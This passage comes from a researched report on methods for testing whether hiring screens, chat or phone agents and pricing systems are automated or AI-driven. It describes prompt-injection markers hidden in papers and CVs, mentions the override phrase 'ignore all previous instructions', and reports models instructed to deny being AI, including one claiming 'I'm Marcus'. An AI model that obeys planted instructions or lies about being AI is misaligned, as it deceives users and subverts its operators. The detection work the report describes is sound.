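More applications can show whether a rejection came from a fixed age rule or a recruiter's prejudice. Suppose an employer invites a woman of 45 and rejects an otherwise identical woman of 65. The investigator next tries 55. If she is rejected, the investigator tries 50, and keeps halving the gap between the oldest age invited and the youngest rejected. About five applications are enough to find the age at which the answer changes. Several more pairs on either side of that age then show whether it changes every time. A recruiter who dislikes older applicants would probably be harsher at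 60 than at 50, but is unlikely to treat 54 and 55 completely differently.

A sharp cut-off shows that a rule is being applied, but a clerk with a checklist would also reject everyone who has 11 months of experience if the list requires 12. The cut-off is stronger evidence of automation when the rejections also come within minutes at any hour. Investigators testing only for automation can also use fields that raise fewer legal issues than age, such as years of experience or the number of hours an applicant can work.

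The same approach can help distinguish a keyword filter from a language model. Testers send two CVs that describe the same skill, but only one uses the exact words of the advertisement. A person who knows the job should treat them alike, while a keyword filter will favour the CV with the matching words. A language model can usually recognise the paraphrase, so its treatment of the two CVs should be closer to the person's.

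A language model can be as literal as a filter if the employer sets it up that way, so a literal result does not rule out AI. Privacy International gave Talenteria a screening question about programming languages, with "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The test candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL and mentioned an AI coding tool. The platform gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match", with an AI-written explanation that Java and C# were missing and that other languages were not on the list. A technical recruiter would probably have been more generous to someone who knew C++ and Rust. Talenteria responded that such questions are meant for strict requirements like a licence or permission to work.

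### Preference for machine-written text

Screening software may also rate a CV higher if other software wrote it. Privacy International's staff gave ChatGPT a list of their past jobs and the full job advertisement, then asked it for a CV. They submitted the result uncorrected. One CV still contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]".

Both platforms scored the ChatGPT versions of the CVs higher than the ones the staff had written. On Talenteria, the ChatGPT version of the technologist's CV scored 4.57 nearly every time, while the best human-written copy scored 3.3. On Manatal, it scored between 55 and 78 percent, while most of the human-written copies scored 28 percent. If the cut-off on Talenteria had been 6 out of 10, an outside tester would have missed the difference there because both versions would have failed.

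The experiment does not show that the platforms scored CVs higher because AI wrote them. The human-written CVs were deliberately bare, while the ChatGPT versions used the language of the advertisement, so a simple keyword filter could have produced a similar result. Talenteria argued that a CV closely tailored to a job description scores higher because it contains more matching terms, and Privacy International accepted that keywords might be the reason.

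In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang had language models compare human-written CVs with versions that a model had written. The models tended to prefer their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

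This is promising for an investigator, but these were simulations in which the model read the text directly. A real system may first reduce the CV to a list of skills and dates, which would remove most of the style. Simple measures that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing also cut the bias by more than half, and an employer's supplier could use them too.

People like polished writing too. Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton reported in 2023 on an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online labour market. Those offered software that corrected and improved the writing in their CVs were 8 percent more likely to get hired. If an employer favours the machine-written member of a pair, the reason may therefore be that its human recruiters dislike spelling mistakes.

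The investigator can reduce this problem by starting with a well-edited human CV and asking a model to rewrite it without changing the facts or the important keywords. Experienced recruiters should read both versions without knowing which is which, and the investigator should use pairs that the recruiters rate about equally. Giving people a reason to prefer the human version may work even better. The leftover placeholder in Privacy International's CV would do this, because a recruiter who noticed it would probably think the applicant careless. If an employer repeatedly invited the applicant with the placeholder and rejected the other, it would be unlikely that anyone had read both CVs closely, although a recruiter who skims for keywords could make that mistake a few times.

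### Planted instructions

Planting an instruction tests for a language model more directly than any of these methods. So far, the technique is best developed in academic peer review, where some reviewers have passed off a chatbot's work as their own.

Vishisht Rao, Nihar Shah and colleagues developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). Conference organisers hide an instruction in each paper's PDF before sending it to reviewers. If a reviewer uploads the file to a chatbot, the instruction tells the model to put a particular marker in the review, such as a certain opening phrase or a reference to an invented work. The organisers then search the reviews for the markers.

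The marker has to be random. Many honest reviewers would write that a paper "makes a valuable contribution", so finding that phrase would prove nothing. If the organisers draw each marker at random from a long list, they can calculate the chance that an honest review contains it without knowing how reviewers write. Rao and colleagues designed their tests to limit the chance of even one false accusation across all of a conference's reviews.

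The International Conference on Machine Learning used a version of this in 2026. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper for language models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of about 170,000. A reviewer who happened to use two phrases from the list would have had roughly a one in 14 billion chance of using the right two. In March the organisers reported that they had caught 506 reviewers breaking the agreement in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews. They checked the flagged reviews by hand and rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

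The false positive rate was therefore close to zero, but nobody knows how many offenders the test missed. A reviewer could have deleted the odd phrases or pasted in only part of the paper, so the 795 reviews are best read as a minimum.

The method is harder to use on employers because they return so little text. A reviewer has to write a page or more, and the marker can appear anywhere in it, but a rejected applicant usually gets a standard email. A harmless instruction only asks for an unusual phrase, so the test needs a reply that could contain it. The phrase might appear in written feedback, or in questions from an automated interviewer that has read the CV.

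Both platforms that Privacy International tested wrote a short summary of each candidate for the recruiter. Applicants may be able to obtain this summary, because EU and UK data protection law lets them ask an employer for the personal data it holds about them. California gives applicants to larger companies a similar right. If the summary contained the random phrase, that single case would be strong evidence that a language model had processed the CV. The applicant would have to be real, because an invented person has no data rights.

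Even then, the phrase would not show that the model influenced the decision. A recruiter might read the CV, reject the applicant and only then ask a chatbot to draft a polite letter, which could contain the phrase.

The alternative is to instruct the model to rate the applicant highly and check from the decision whether it did. This carries the legal risk described earlier, and it may not work well. Applicants have been trying it for their own benefit, and recruitment companies look for such instructions. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, around 10 percent of those it scanned with AI. Newer models are also better at ignoring instructions in the documents they read. An employer that does not react to the instruction may still be using AI.

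Recruiters sometimes see hidden text. White letters on a white page become visible when a recruitment system converts the CV to plain text, and a blind recruiter's screen reader may read them aloud. A recruiter who finds an instruction to award top marks will probably reject the applicant. The investigator can control for this by sending a third CV with equally long hidden text but no instruction, such as a sentence about the weather. If both CVs with hidden text do worse than the one without, the employer or its software is probably penalising hidden text. If only the CV with the instruction does better, a language model has probably followed it.

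### A complete test of one employer

The plan described earlier would send 20 matched pairs of CVs over two months to the New York retailer that hires cashiers all year. Cashier jobs attract many applicants, and the ICO found employers using automated tools for that kind of vacancy.

The investigator first asks the retailer in writing whether software scores, ranks or rejects its applicants. The investigator also notes which recruitment system runs the application page, because this narrows down the tools the retailer might be using.

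The CVs need a trial run before any go to the retailer. Using Privacy International's method, the investigator opens trial employer accounts on several recruitment platforms, posts the retailer's own advertisement and submits each CV several times. These accounts show the scores, so the investigator can drop any change to a CV that makes less difference than the normal variation between identical CVs. A change that adds 0.3 points is of little use if the same CV's score varies by 1.7 points between submissions. Experienced recruiters, who aren't told the purpose, then judge the same CVs by hand, mixed in with ordinary ones. The platforms' scores serve as the reference sample for AI screening, and the recruiters' judgements as the one for human screening. Neither matches the retailer's screening exactly, since it may have configured its software differently and its staff may be busier.

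The investigator then writes four kinds of pair. The table gives the result to expect from each kind of screening.

| Difference within the pair | Human recruiter | Fixed rule or keyword filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 months of experience, when the advertisement requires a year | Sometimes matters | Changes the answer every time | Usually matters a little, unless told to enforce the requirement |
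| "Cashier", or a description of the same work in other words | Little or no difference | Favours "cashier" | Little difference |
| Edited by a person, or rewritten by a language model with the same facts and keywords | Little difference, if the trial run worked | No difference | Often favours the rewritten version |
| Duplicates, with new names and slightly different wording | Some variation | No variation | Some variation near the cut-off |

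A strict rule should give the same result every time, so three pairs of each of the first two kinds should be enough to reveal one. The investigator assigns ten pairs to the rewritten CVs because a language model only tends to rate them higher. The last four pairs are duplicates. The CVs range from barely adequate to good, and all meet the basic requirements except those with 11 months of experience.

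A retailer with many branches often posts nearly the same advertisement for each. The investigator can send the two members of a pair to different branches in the city, much as Privacy International sent one copy to each of its ten listings. This makes a manager less likely to notice two similar CVs. Some branches will need staff more urgently than others, so the investigator chooses at random which branch gets which version. The duplicates also go to different branches, so they measure this variation too.

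The investigator sends both applications in a pair on the same day and at about the same hour, in random order. Half the pairs are sent during working hours and half at night. The invented applicants are all of a similar age and have names that suggest the same sex and ethnic background. The investigator assigns the names to the versions at random and gives each applicant a separate email address and phone number. The investigator also saves each email with its full header, which records when the message was sent.

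A colleague who doesn't know which version is which classifies each outcome as an invitation, a rejection or no reply after 30 days. Before sending the first application, the investigator writes down which comparison matters most, what result would count as positive and when the test will stop. The investigator withdraws an application as soon as it receives an invitation.

Suppose in all three of the first pairs the retailer rejects the applicant with 11 months of experience within minutes and invites the one with 12. It also favours the CV containing the word "cashier" every time and shows no preference for the rewritten CVs. The retailer is probably using a keyword filter with a minimum requirement, which New York would not treat as AI if a manager chose the keywords.

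Suppose instead that the paraphrases make no difference, the rewritten CV does better in eight of the ten pairs and never does worse, and one of the four duplicate pairs gets different answers. Rejections arrive after about 20 minutes, day and night. Each result could have another cause, but together they fit a language model much better than a recruiter or a filter. The strength of this evidence still depends on how often the recruiters in the trial run also preferred the rewritten CVs. At this point the investigator could ask a few real job seekers to add a harmless instruction to their own truthful CVs, asking any model that reads them to include a random phrase in its response, and then to request written feedback. If the phrase appeared in the feedback, it would confirm that a model had read the CV, though not that the model had influenced the decision.

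If the retailer shows no preference, the investigator cannot conclude that it doesn't use AI to screen applicants. All 40 applicants might have been well above its cut-off, or all well below it, which a second round with weaker or stronger CVs could check. The retailer might use AI only for its graduate scheme, which the investigator could test separately. Its software might also discard writing style before it scores anyone.

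## Testing whether a chat or phone agent is a machine

A tester can get much more evidence from a chat agent than from a job rejection, which is usually one line long. The agent replies in whole sentences, and the tester can ask follow-up questions. Fair housing investigators have used such conversations in a lawsuit about a leasing assistant in Illinois.

### Open Communities v. Harbor Group

Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent a flat in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb, in a complex managed by a national company, Harbor Group. She had a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal benefit that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent. According to Open Communities (2024), a local fair housing group, the AI leasing agent on Harbor Group's website told her the company would not accept the voucher. Illinois forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, and Richardson complained to Open Communities.

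Open Communities then spent more than six months investigating Harbor's practices in several states. It reported that AI had turned away voucher holders at more than 100 properties. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* instead reports more than 100 automated responses, rather than properties. In September 2023 the group and Richardson sued Harbor, several related companies and PERQ, which had supplied the assistant. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) reports that the plaintiffs accused the defendants of intentionally using PERQ's system to announce a blanket ban on vouchers. Because 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois are Black, the plaintiffs argued that the ban amounted to racial discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

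Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes the assistant as "preprogrammed conversational artificial intelligence posing as a leasing assistant" that detected that a renter had a voucher and then issued the refusal. The group's announcements do not explain how it established that the assistant was software. The same refusal at 100 properties would fit a program, but a company can also give its human staff a script. PERQ's role is better evidence, because the settlement refers to its "automated AI leasing assistance services". The investigators also had less need to prove that the assistant was software than someone enforcing a disclosure law would, since their discrimination claim did not depend on whether a person or a program had delivered the refusal.

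The parties settled in January 2024 through a consent decree filed with the court. According to Evanston Now, the decree bars Harbor from rejecting voucher holders solely because of their source of income. Harbor had to report to Open Communities for two years on voucher applications and denials in eight states. PERQ promised not to provide any client with a bot that illegally turned voucher holders away, and both companies agreed to write suitable answers with Open Communities. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the financial terms were kept confidential. None of the terms that Evanston Now and Open Communities describe required the assistant to tell renters that it was software.

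Lawyers for landlords expect more of these investigations. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026) warns that anyone can start a conversation with a leasing chatbot, repeat it and keep the transcript, whereas housing testers used to rely on their memory of a visit. Comparing properties may be enough to raise suspicion that an agent is a machine. Forney's Findings' *Despite unclear accountability rules, housing providers implement AI leasing agents* describes "Ivy Lane", who has a numbered email address at each of dozens of buildings around Washington and answers at all hours. She is a chatbot named after the street where the property manager, Bozzuto, is based. The newsletter says the company has never publicly acknowledged it.

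### Asking directly

The simplest test is to ask the agent whether it is human. For *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries ambiguous conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the agent was human. Participants asked outright in only 31 percent of their responses. In others, they asked a personal question, such as whether the agent was married, or requested something a machine might be unable to do, such as join a video call.

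The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The text models said they were AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10 and 57 percent. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which disclosed most often, did so less than half the time for some wordings, so testers should each ask in their own words.

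An operator can conceal its software with a one-sentence instruction. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the models that had disclosed most, their disclosure rate fell to between 3 and 27 percent. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with older models. When told to hide that they were AI, all six text models disclosed it less than 1.5 percent of the time. One replied, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." The rate stayed below 25 percent even with an added instruction to always disclose when asked.

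Concealment can also be accidental. Assigning a name, sex and age cut disclosure from almost 100 percent to under 50 percent in most of the text models that Gausen and colleagues tested. An operator can reverse some of this effect. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports that 16 models in professional roles, such as financial adviser, acknowledged being AI in 22.7 percent of responses to questions about their expertise, and in 66.6 percent when instructed to answer honestly if asked about their true nature.

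An investigator can usually believe an agent that says it is an AI, but a denial is only weak evidence that the agent is human. Suppose a person always says no, while a model instructed to hide that it is an AI admits it between 3 and 27 percent of the time. The person is then only 1.03 to 1.37 times as likely as the model to give an answer that doesn't admit to being AI. The denial is still worth saving because, if other tests show that the agent is software, it is a record of a false statement to a customer, which is the conduct California's bot law addresses.

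### Judging the conversation

Chatbots used to be easy to recognise after a few minutes. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute games of this kind for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. They picked it 36 percent of the time without that persona, and picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

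GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and newer models can write their own personas. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for models because they are trained on less of it (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. A tester's report that an agent "sounded human" is therefore poor evidence that it is human.

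In 61 percent of Jones and Bergen's games, judges chatted about daily life or personal details, but they were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. The Finnish judges did somewhat better with questions about the known limits of language models, but they tried this in only 24 exchanges.

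A tester could ask a letting agent to explain the deposit rules as a limerick. A busy employee would probably ignore the request or ask why, while a language model might write the limerick in seconds. A refusal is less informative, because many operators tell their software to discuss only the business.

### Speed, simultaneous questions and repeated wording

These Turing tests reveal little about reply speed because the researchers removed it as a clue. Jones and Bergen delayed the AI's messages according to their length and that of the message before, and Segersven and Henttonen showed the judge both answers at once. An operator can add a delay too. The investigator therefore needs to know what causes the delay as well as how long it is. A simple model is

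T = a + bL + cQ

where T is the time until the reply arrives, L is its length in words and Q is the number of other customers waiting. The constant a covers reading the question, b is the extra time for each word, and c is the extra time for each customer in the queue.

A person who types 40 words a minute needs three minutes to type a 120-word answer. If the answer arrives within five seconds, nobody typed it in that time, though somebody could have pasted a template. The tester can make a template unlikely by asking a question with several parts that depend on the tester's own circumstances.

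If ten testers write at once and one person answers them all, the last tester waits much longer than the first. Software can answer all ten without a queue. It can also fake a typing delay, but it is less likely to fake a queue, because the operator would have to keep customers waiting for no reason. A call centre with 50 staff could also answer ten testers at once, so the method works best on small firms or late at night.

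If five testers ask the same question and get the same 60 words back, the answer came from a template or script. If the facts match but the wording differs, a person or a language model probably wrote each reply. Spencer Fane notes that many leasing chatbots combine scripted safeguards with generated text, so one program may produce both patterns. It might repeat an approved paragraph about vouchers word for word but generate a new answer about parking. Investigators should therefore compare answers to routine and unusual questions separately.

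### Phone agents

Machines have had more trouble passing for human in speech. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded conversations between 28 people and nine speech systems available in 2025, most lasting less than a minute. They asked 397 listeners to judge whether one of the speakers was human. Listeners took the systems for human between 7 and 31 percent of the time. The systems' logic and memory were close to human level, but their rhythm, stress and emotion were not, and they rarely hesitated or said "um".

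Synthetic voices were still recognisable in late 2026. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared actors improvising as customer service staff with six commercial systems speaking the same lines, all played through a simulated phone line. Listeners chose the synthetic voice as the one that sounded more like a real person in only 19 percent of trials.

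A tester has a harder task than those listeners because the tester has no human version of the same sentence to compare. Listeners also mistake people for machines. In Li and colleagues' test, they took about 13 percent of English conversations between people, and 30 percent of Chinese ones, for machine speech. Some call centres also use software that changes an employee's accent, which could make a real person sound synthetic. Where the law allows recording, the tester should play the calls to several listeners, mixed in with known human and synthetic voices, without saying which is which. Off-the-shelf software cannot replace the listeners. Girard and colleagues tried three programs that score how natural speech sounds, and all three rated the actors below every synthetic system.

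Interrupting the agent may reveal more than listening to its voice. Li and colleagues left out many human conversations with interruptions because many of the speech systems could not yet handle them. They also evened out the pauses between speakers, so their results do not show how much the timing of replies would have helped to identify a machine. A tester can change the question halfway through the agent's answer and note how it reacts, though newer systems may handle this better.

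### How well text detectors work

An investigator with a transcript can also run it through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, tested four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and CVs. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set. The table gives the range of error rates, in percent, across types of text. The range for missed AI text also covers differences between the four models.

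| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed, passages under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 22 |
| OriginalityAI | 0 to 2.2 | 0 to 4.5 | Rejected some passages as too short |
| GPTZero | 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 44 |
| RoBERTa (free, open source) | 31 to 78 | 0.5 to 51 | 0 to 44 |

The first two columns of error rates are close to a best case, because the economists tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages. The worst results for very short text come from a few news items. On short product reviews, GPTZero missed at most 13 percent and Pangram 1.5 percent.

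Jabarian and Imas also put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories. OriginalityAI missed around 5 percent of the longer passages and up to 21 percent of the shorter ones, while Pangram caught nearly all the longer ones and most of the shorter ones. Jabarian and Imas expect detection and evasion tools to keep adapting to each other, so an investigator should test a detector against current models and rewriting tools before relying on it.

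*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. When GPTZero compared a human's side of a game with an AI's, it picked out the human 89 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 77 percent when it classified one participant at a time, which is closer to an investigator's task. The human judges had been right in 55 percent of the same games. Longer conversations were not consistently easier to classify.

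Checking short messages one by one also raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3 percent of short human messages, roughly GPTZero's rate on short reviews. If a person sends 20 messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 percent. It is better to test all the agent's messages together as one text, provided a person did not take over from a bot partway through.

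A detector identifies who wrote the words, not who is running the conversation, so even a perfect one would not answer the investigator's question. A scripted bot sends sentences that a person may have written, so a detector could reasonably classify them as human. GPTZero was right only 59 percent of the time in the comparisons that involved ELIZA, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised it every time. The opposite mistake is likely when an employee asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and pastes it into the chat. The detector correctly finds AI text, but a person is handling the conversation. Jabarian and Imas note that current detectors cannot determine when in the writing process someone used a model, so they may also flag an employee who wrote the reply and had a model polish it.

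### Ten testers and one letting agent

Suppose a small New York letting agency has a chat window on its website where "Sophie" answers questions. The agency doesn't mention automation. Sophie could be an employee with a folder of templates, a scripted bot that matches keywords to stored answers, or a language model. New York City's proposed customer service rule would cover both kinds of software, but a law limited to AI might not cover the scripted bot.

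At 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, ten testers open a chat within the same minute. Five use identical words to ask whether a certain flat is available and allows cats, and the other five ask in their own words. Once they have replies, each tester sends a longer, three-part question. One tester asks whether a 2.2-metre sofa will fit in the lift, who could approve bringing it in over the balcony, and whether 12 days of double rent would cost less than storage at $20 a day. The others ask equally specific questions about different problems. At 3 a.m. on Sunday, five testers return with new questions. They all wait until the end to ask whether Sophie is a person, because the question might prompt the agency to change how it replies.

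| Test | Employee with templates | Scripted bot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question in identical words | Identical answers, one after another | Identical answers at once | Same facts at once, usually in different words |
| Same question in other words | Same template | May miss the meaning | Usually understands |
| Three-part question | Slow reply, perhaps to only some parts | Stock reply or a menu | Quick reply to every part |
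| Questions at 3 a.m. | Usually no reply until morning | Same as daytime | Same as daytime |
| "Are you a person?" | Yes | Stock reply | Depends on its instructions |

The investigator first collects reference samples by putting the same questions to a few letting agents who have agreed to answer by hand and to trial versions of leasing chatbots.

Suppose all ten testers get the same 40-word answer about the flat within three seconds. One employee who needed 20 seconds to read each message and paste a template would have kept the last tester waiting 200 seconds, so an employee working alone is very unlikely. Either a keyword script or a language model could still have sent the answer. The testers then ask their three-part questions and get ten different replies of 90 to 130 words, all within 15 seconds and all covering the three parts. Typing even the shortest would take over two minutes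 at 40 words a minute, and nobody writing a keyword script could have anticipated the question about the sofa. Sophie replies just as quickly at 3 a.m. and tells eight testers that she is "part of the leasing team". The best explanation is a language model with a stored answer for common questions, and the wording of the replies might also help identify which model it is.

If the long replies arrived one at a time over 20 minutes and nobody answered on Sunday until the office opened, the delays would instead suggest a person. If a detector also flagged the combined text, Sophie might be an employee who pastes in AI drafts. The agency could then argue that the proposed rule doesn't cover it, because an employee reads every message. This argument would be weaker if she sent the drafts without reading them, but the testers couldn't tell from the replies whether she had read them.

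## Testing whether an algorithm sets the price

Prices are easier to test from outside than hiring decisions. Twenty people can look up the same box of cereal in the same shop at the same moment without taking an interview from a real applicant, as a hiring test can. Because they all look at once, any difference in price cannot be due to a change in stock or prices between visits, as it can in a housing test. The results are also numbers, so testers don't have to judge whether one shopper was treated better than another.

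Paired testing works only when a seller charges people different prices. Many pricing algorithms show everyone the same price and change it often, perhaps to follow a rival's. Researchers have looked for these algorithms by tracking sellers' prices for months.

### Synchronised shoppers on Instacart

Instacart is a US company that sells groceries from supermarkets online. In September 2025, Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union tested whether it showed everyone the same prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests with 437 volunteers, covering three Safeway stores (one in Seattle and two in Washington, D.C.) and two Target stores (in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio).

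Most volunteers joined a video call, where researchers told them how to open an account, select the chosen store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. For Safeway they chose pickup, and for Target they entered the store's own address, so that the distance to their homes could not affect the price. At the end of the hour they took screenshots, answered a survey about themselves and left without buying anything. One group worked together in a conference room about a mile from a store. Its results were similar to the others, which suggests that the volunteers' locations did not cause the price differences.

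The researchers discarded entries with missing items, the wrong package size or the wrong store, which left 193 shoppers. Of the items they checked, 74 percent had more than one price. The highest price for these items averaged 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The total price of a basket varied by about 7 percent on average.

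Groundwork Collaborative estimates that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 percent of what Instacart says such a family spends. But a family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket and would otherwise have got the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, most of the gains and losses would cancel out.

The pattern of the prices is better evidence than their size. At the Saint Paul Target, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item. About a quarter of shoppers saw a total of $81.24, while 5 percent saw $86.78. Misread screenshots would have scattered the totals instead of producing seven groups with identical prices within each. A price rise during the hour is also an unlikely explanation, and Instacart ruled it out when it told CBS (2025) that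 "prices never change in real time".

A single pair of shoppers could easily have missed this. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of crackers had four prices, which 8, 8, 22 and 62 percent of the shoppers saw. Two people picked at random would see different prices with probability

1 − (0.08² + 0.08² + 0.22² + 0.62²) = 0.55

so almost half of all pairs would find nothing. Five shoppers would see at least two prices about 91 percent of the time.

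### What the test could not settle

The Instacart test showed that shoppers saw different prices for the same item, and the matching lists make it very likely that software was sorting shoppers into groups. The test doesn't explain why a given shopper landed in a particular group. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, where they had the data, past use of Instacart. They found only small differences, which could be due to chance.

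This fits Instacart's account that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The company also said that 10 retailers were running such tests, and that brands advertising on the platform might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. But the survey could not entirely rule out the use of personal data. It averaged fewer than 40 usable shoppers per store, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it did not cover everything a company might know, such as which products a person had looked at but not bought.

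The evidence that Instacart used AI came from its own marketing. In 2022 the company bought Eversight, whose pricing software it advertised as a way to optimise prices "with AI experiments". Its website also said that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". The screenshots alone would also be consistent with a much simpler program that picks one of seven price lists at random, because shoppers would see only the resulting prices even if AI chose which ones to try.

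Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices on Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be. An investigator who found different prices for Target goods could therefore have wrongly blamed Target.

On December 22, 2025, Instacart said it was ending the programme, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* says that retailers could no longer use Instacart's technology to charge different shoppers different prices for the same groceries. Anyone can check this promise by repeating the test.

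### Amazon sellers who track their rivals

If every customer sees the same price, the investigator can look at what makes it change. Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson did this for independent sellers on Amazon in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016). Over about four months in 2014 and 2015, they recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products roughly every 25 minutes.

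They reasoned that a simple pricing program needs a target, such as "one cent below the cheapest rival". For each seller of each product, they compared the price over time with three possible targets: the lowest price, the second-lowest price and Amazon's own price. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two series always rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated. A seller who always stays one cent below the target or 5 percent above it scores 1.

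Chen and colleagues flagged a seller as algorithmic if it met three conditions:

- the correlation with a target was at least 0.7;
- the probability of so strong a correlation by chance was no more than 5 percent;
- the seller had changed the price at least 20 times.

The last condition removes sellers who happened to match a rival once or twice. More than 500 sellers met all three.

The researchers had no list of sellers who used pricing software, so they could not calculate how often the method was wrong. Two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler may both raise their prices when its price goes up, without either watching the other. The method also misses software that sets prices by demand or stock instead of following a rival. A program that undercuts the cheapest seller by a cent is automatic but need not involve AI.

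An investigator with a seller account could rule out shared costs as the reason prices move together. The investigator lists the same product, cuts its price at random times, including the middle of the night, and records which sellers follow and how quickly. A wholesaler's price would not happen to fall at those times. If a rival matches nearly every cut within 15 minutes, software is almost certainly monitoring the price. The cuts should be small and brief because they affect real sellers' earnings.

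### Dating the adoption of pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists have also looked for when a seller's behavior changes. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, which gives researchers a nearly complete record. Pricing software became widely available by mid-2017, but there is no public list of which stations bought it.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu tried to infer from prices whether an algorithm was setting them. They chose three measures that pricing software should affect: how many times a day a gas station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change.

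For each station and each measure, they searched for a *structural break*, a date on which the typical value shifts. In its simplest form, the test works like this. Suppose a station changes its price about five times a day until one day in June and about nine times a day afterwards. The analyst first fits one average to the whole period and adds up the squared errors, S₀. The analyst then splits the period at a date t, fits a separate average to each side, and adds up the errors again, S(t). The improvement is

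F(t) = (n − 2)(S₀ − S(t)) / S(t)

where n is the number of days. The analyst repeats this for every date except those near the beginning and end, and takes the date with the largest F as the likely break. Trying hundreds of dates makes it easier to find a large F by luck, so the threshold has to be higher. For a single date chosen in advance, an F of about 3.8 is significant at the 5 percent level. For a search that leaves out the first and last 15 percent of dates, it takes nearly 9.

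A break in one measure could have many causes, such as a new manager, so Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the measures broke within a few weeks of each other. Many breaks occurred around mid-2017, when the software was spreading, which supports their interpretation. In the 2020 version, profit margins rose by about 9 percent at adopting stations with nearby competitors but did not rise at those without any.

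No station confirmed that it had bought the software. A brand's head office might have taken over pricing from station managers in the same month, which could change all three measures without any AI. A station could also seem to adopt the software because its neighbour did. If the neighbour starts changing prices twice as often, a manager who still sets prices by hand may change them more often in response. Such mistakes matter less in a study that estimates an average effect across thousands of stations than in an accusation against one of them.

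### New York's price disclosure law

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has applied since November 2025. A seller covered by the law must place this notice next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) are much easier for an outsider to work with than those in New York City's hiring law. The section defines an algorithm as any automated computational process that follows a set of rules, so an investigator need not prove that AI is involved. It defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device. The law sets no minimum for how much weight the data must have in setting the price. It exempts insurers, many financial companies, discounts for existing subscribers, and taxi and ride-share fares that use location only to calculate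 the trip's distance and duration.

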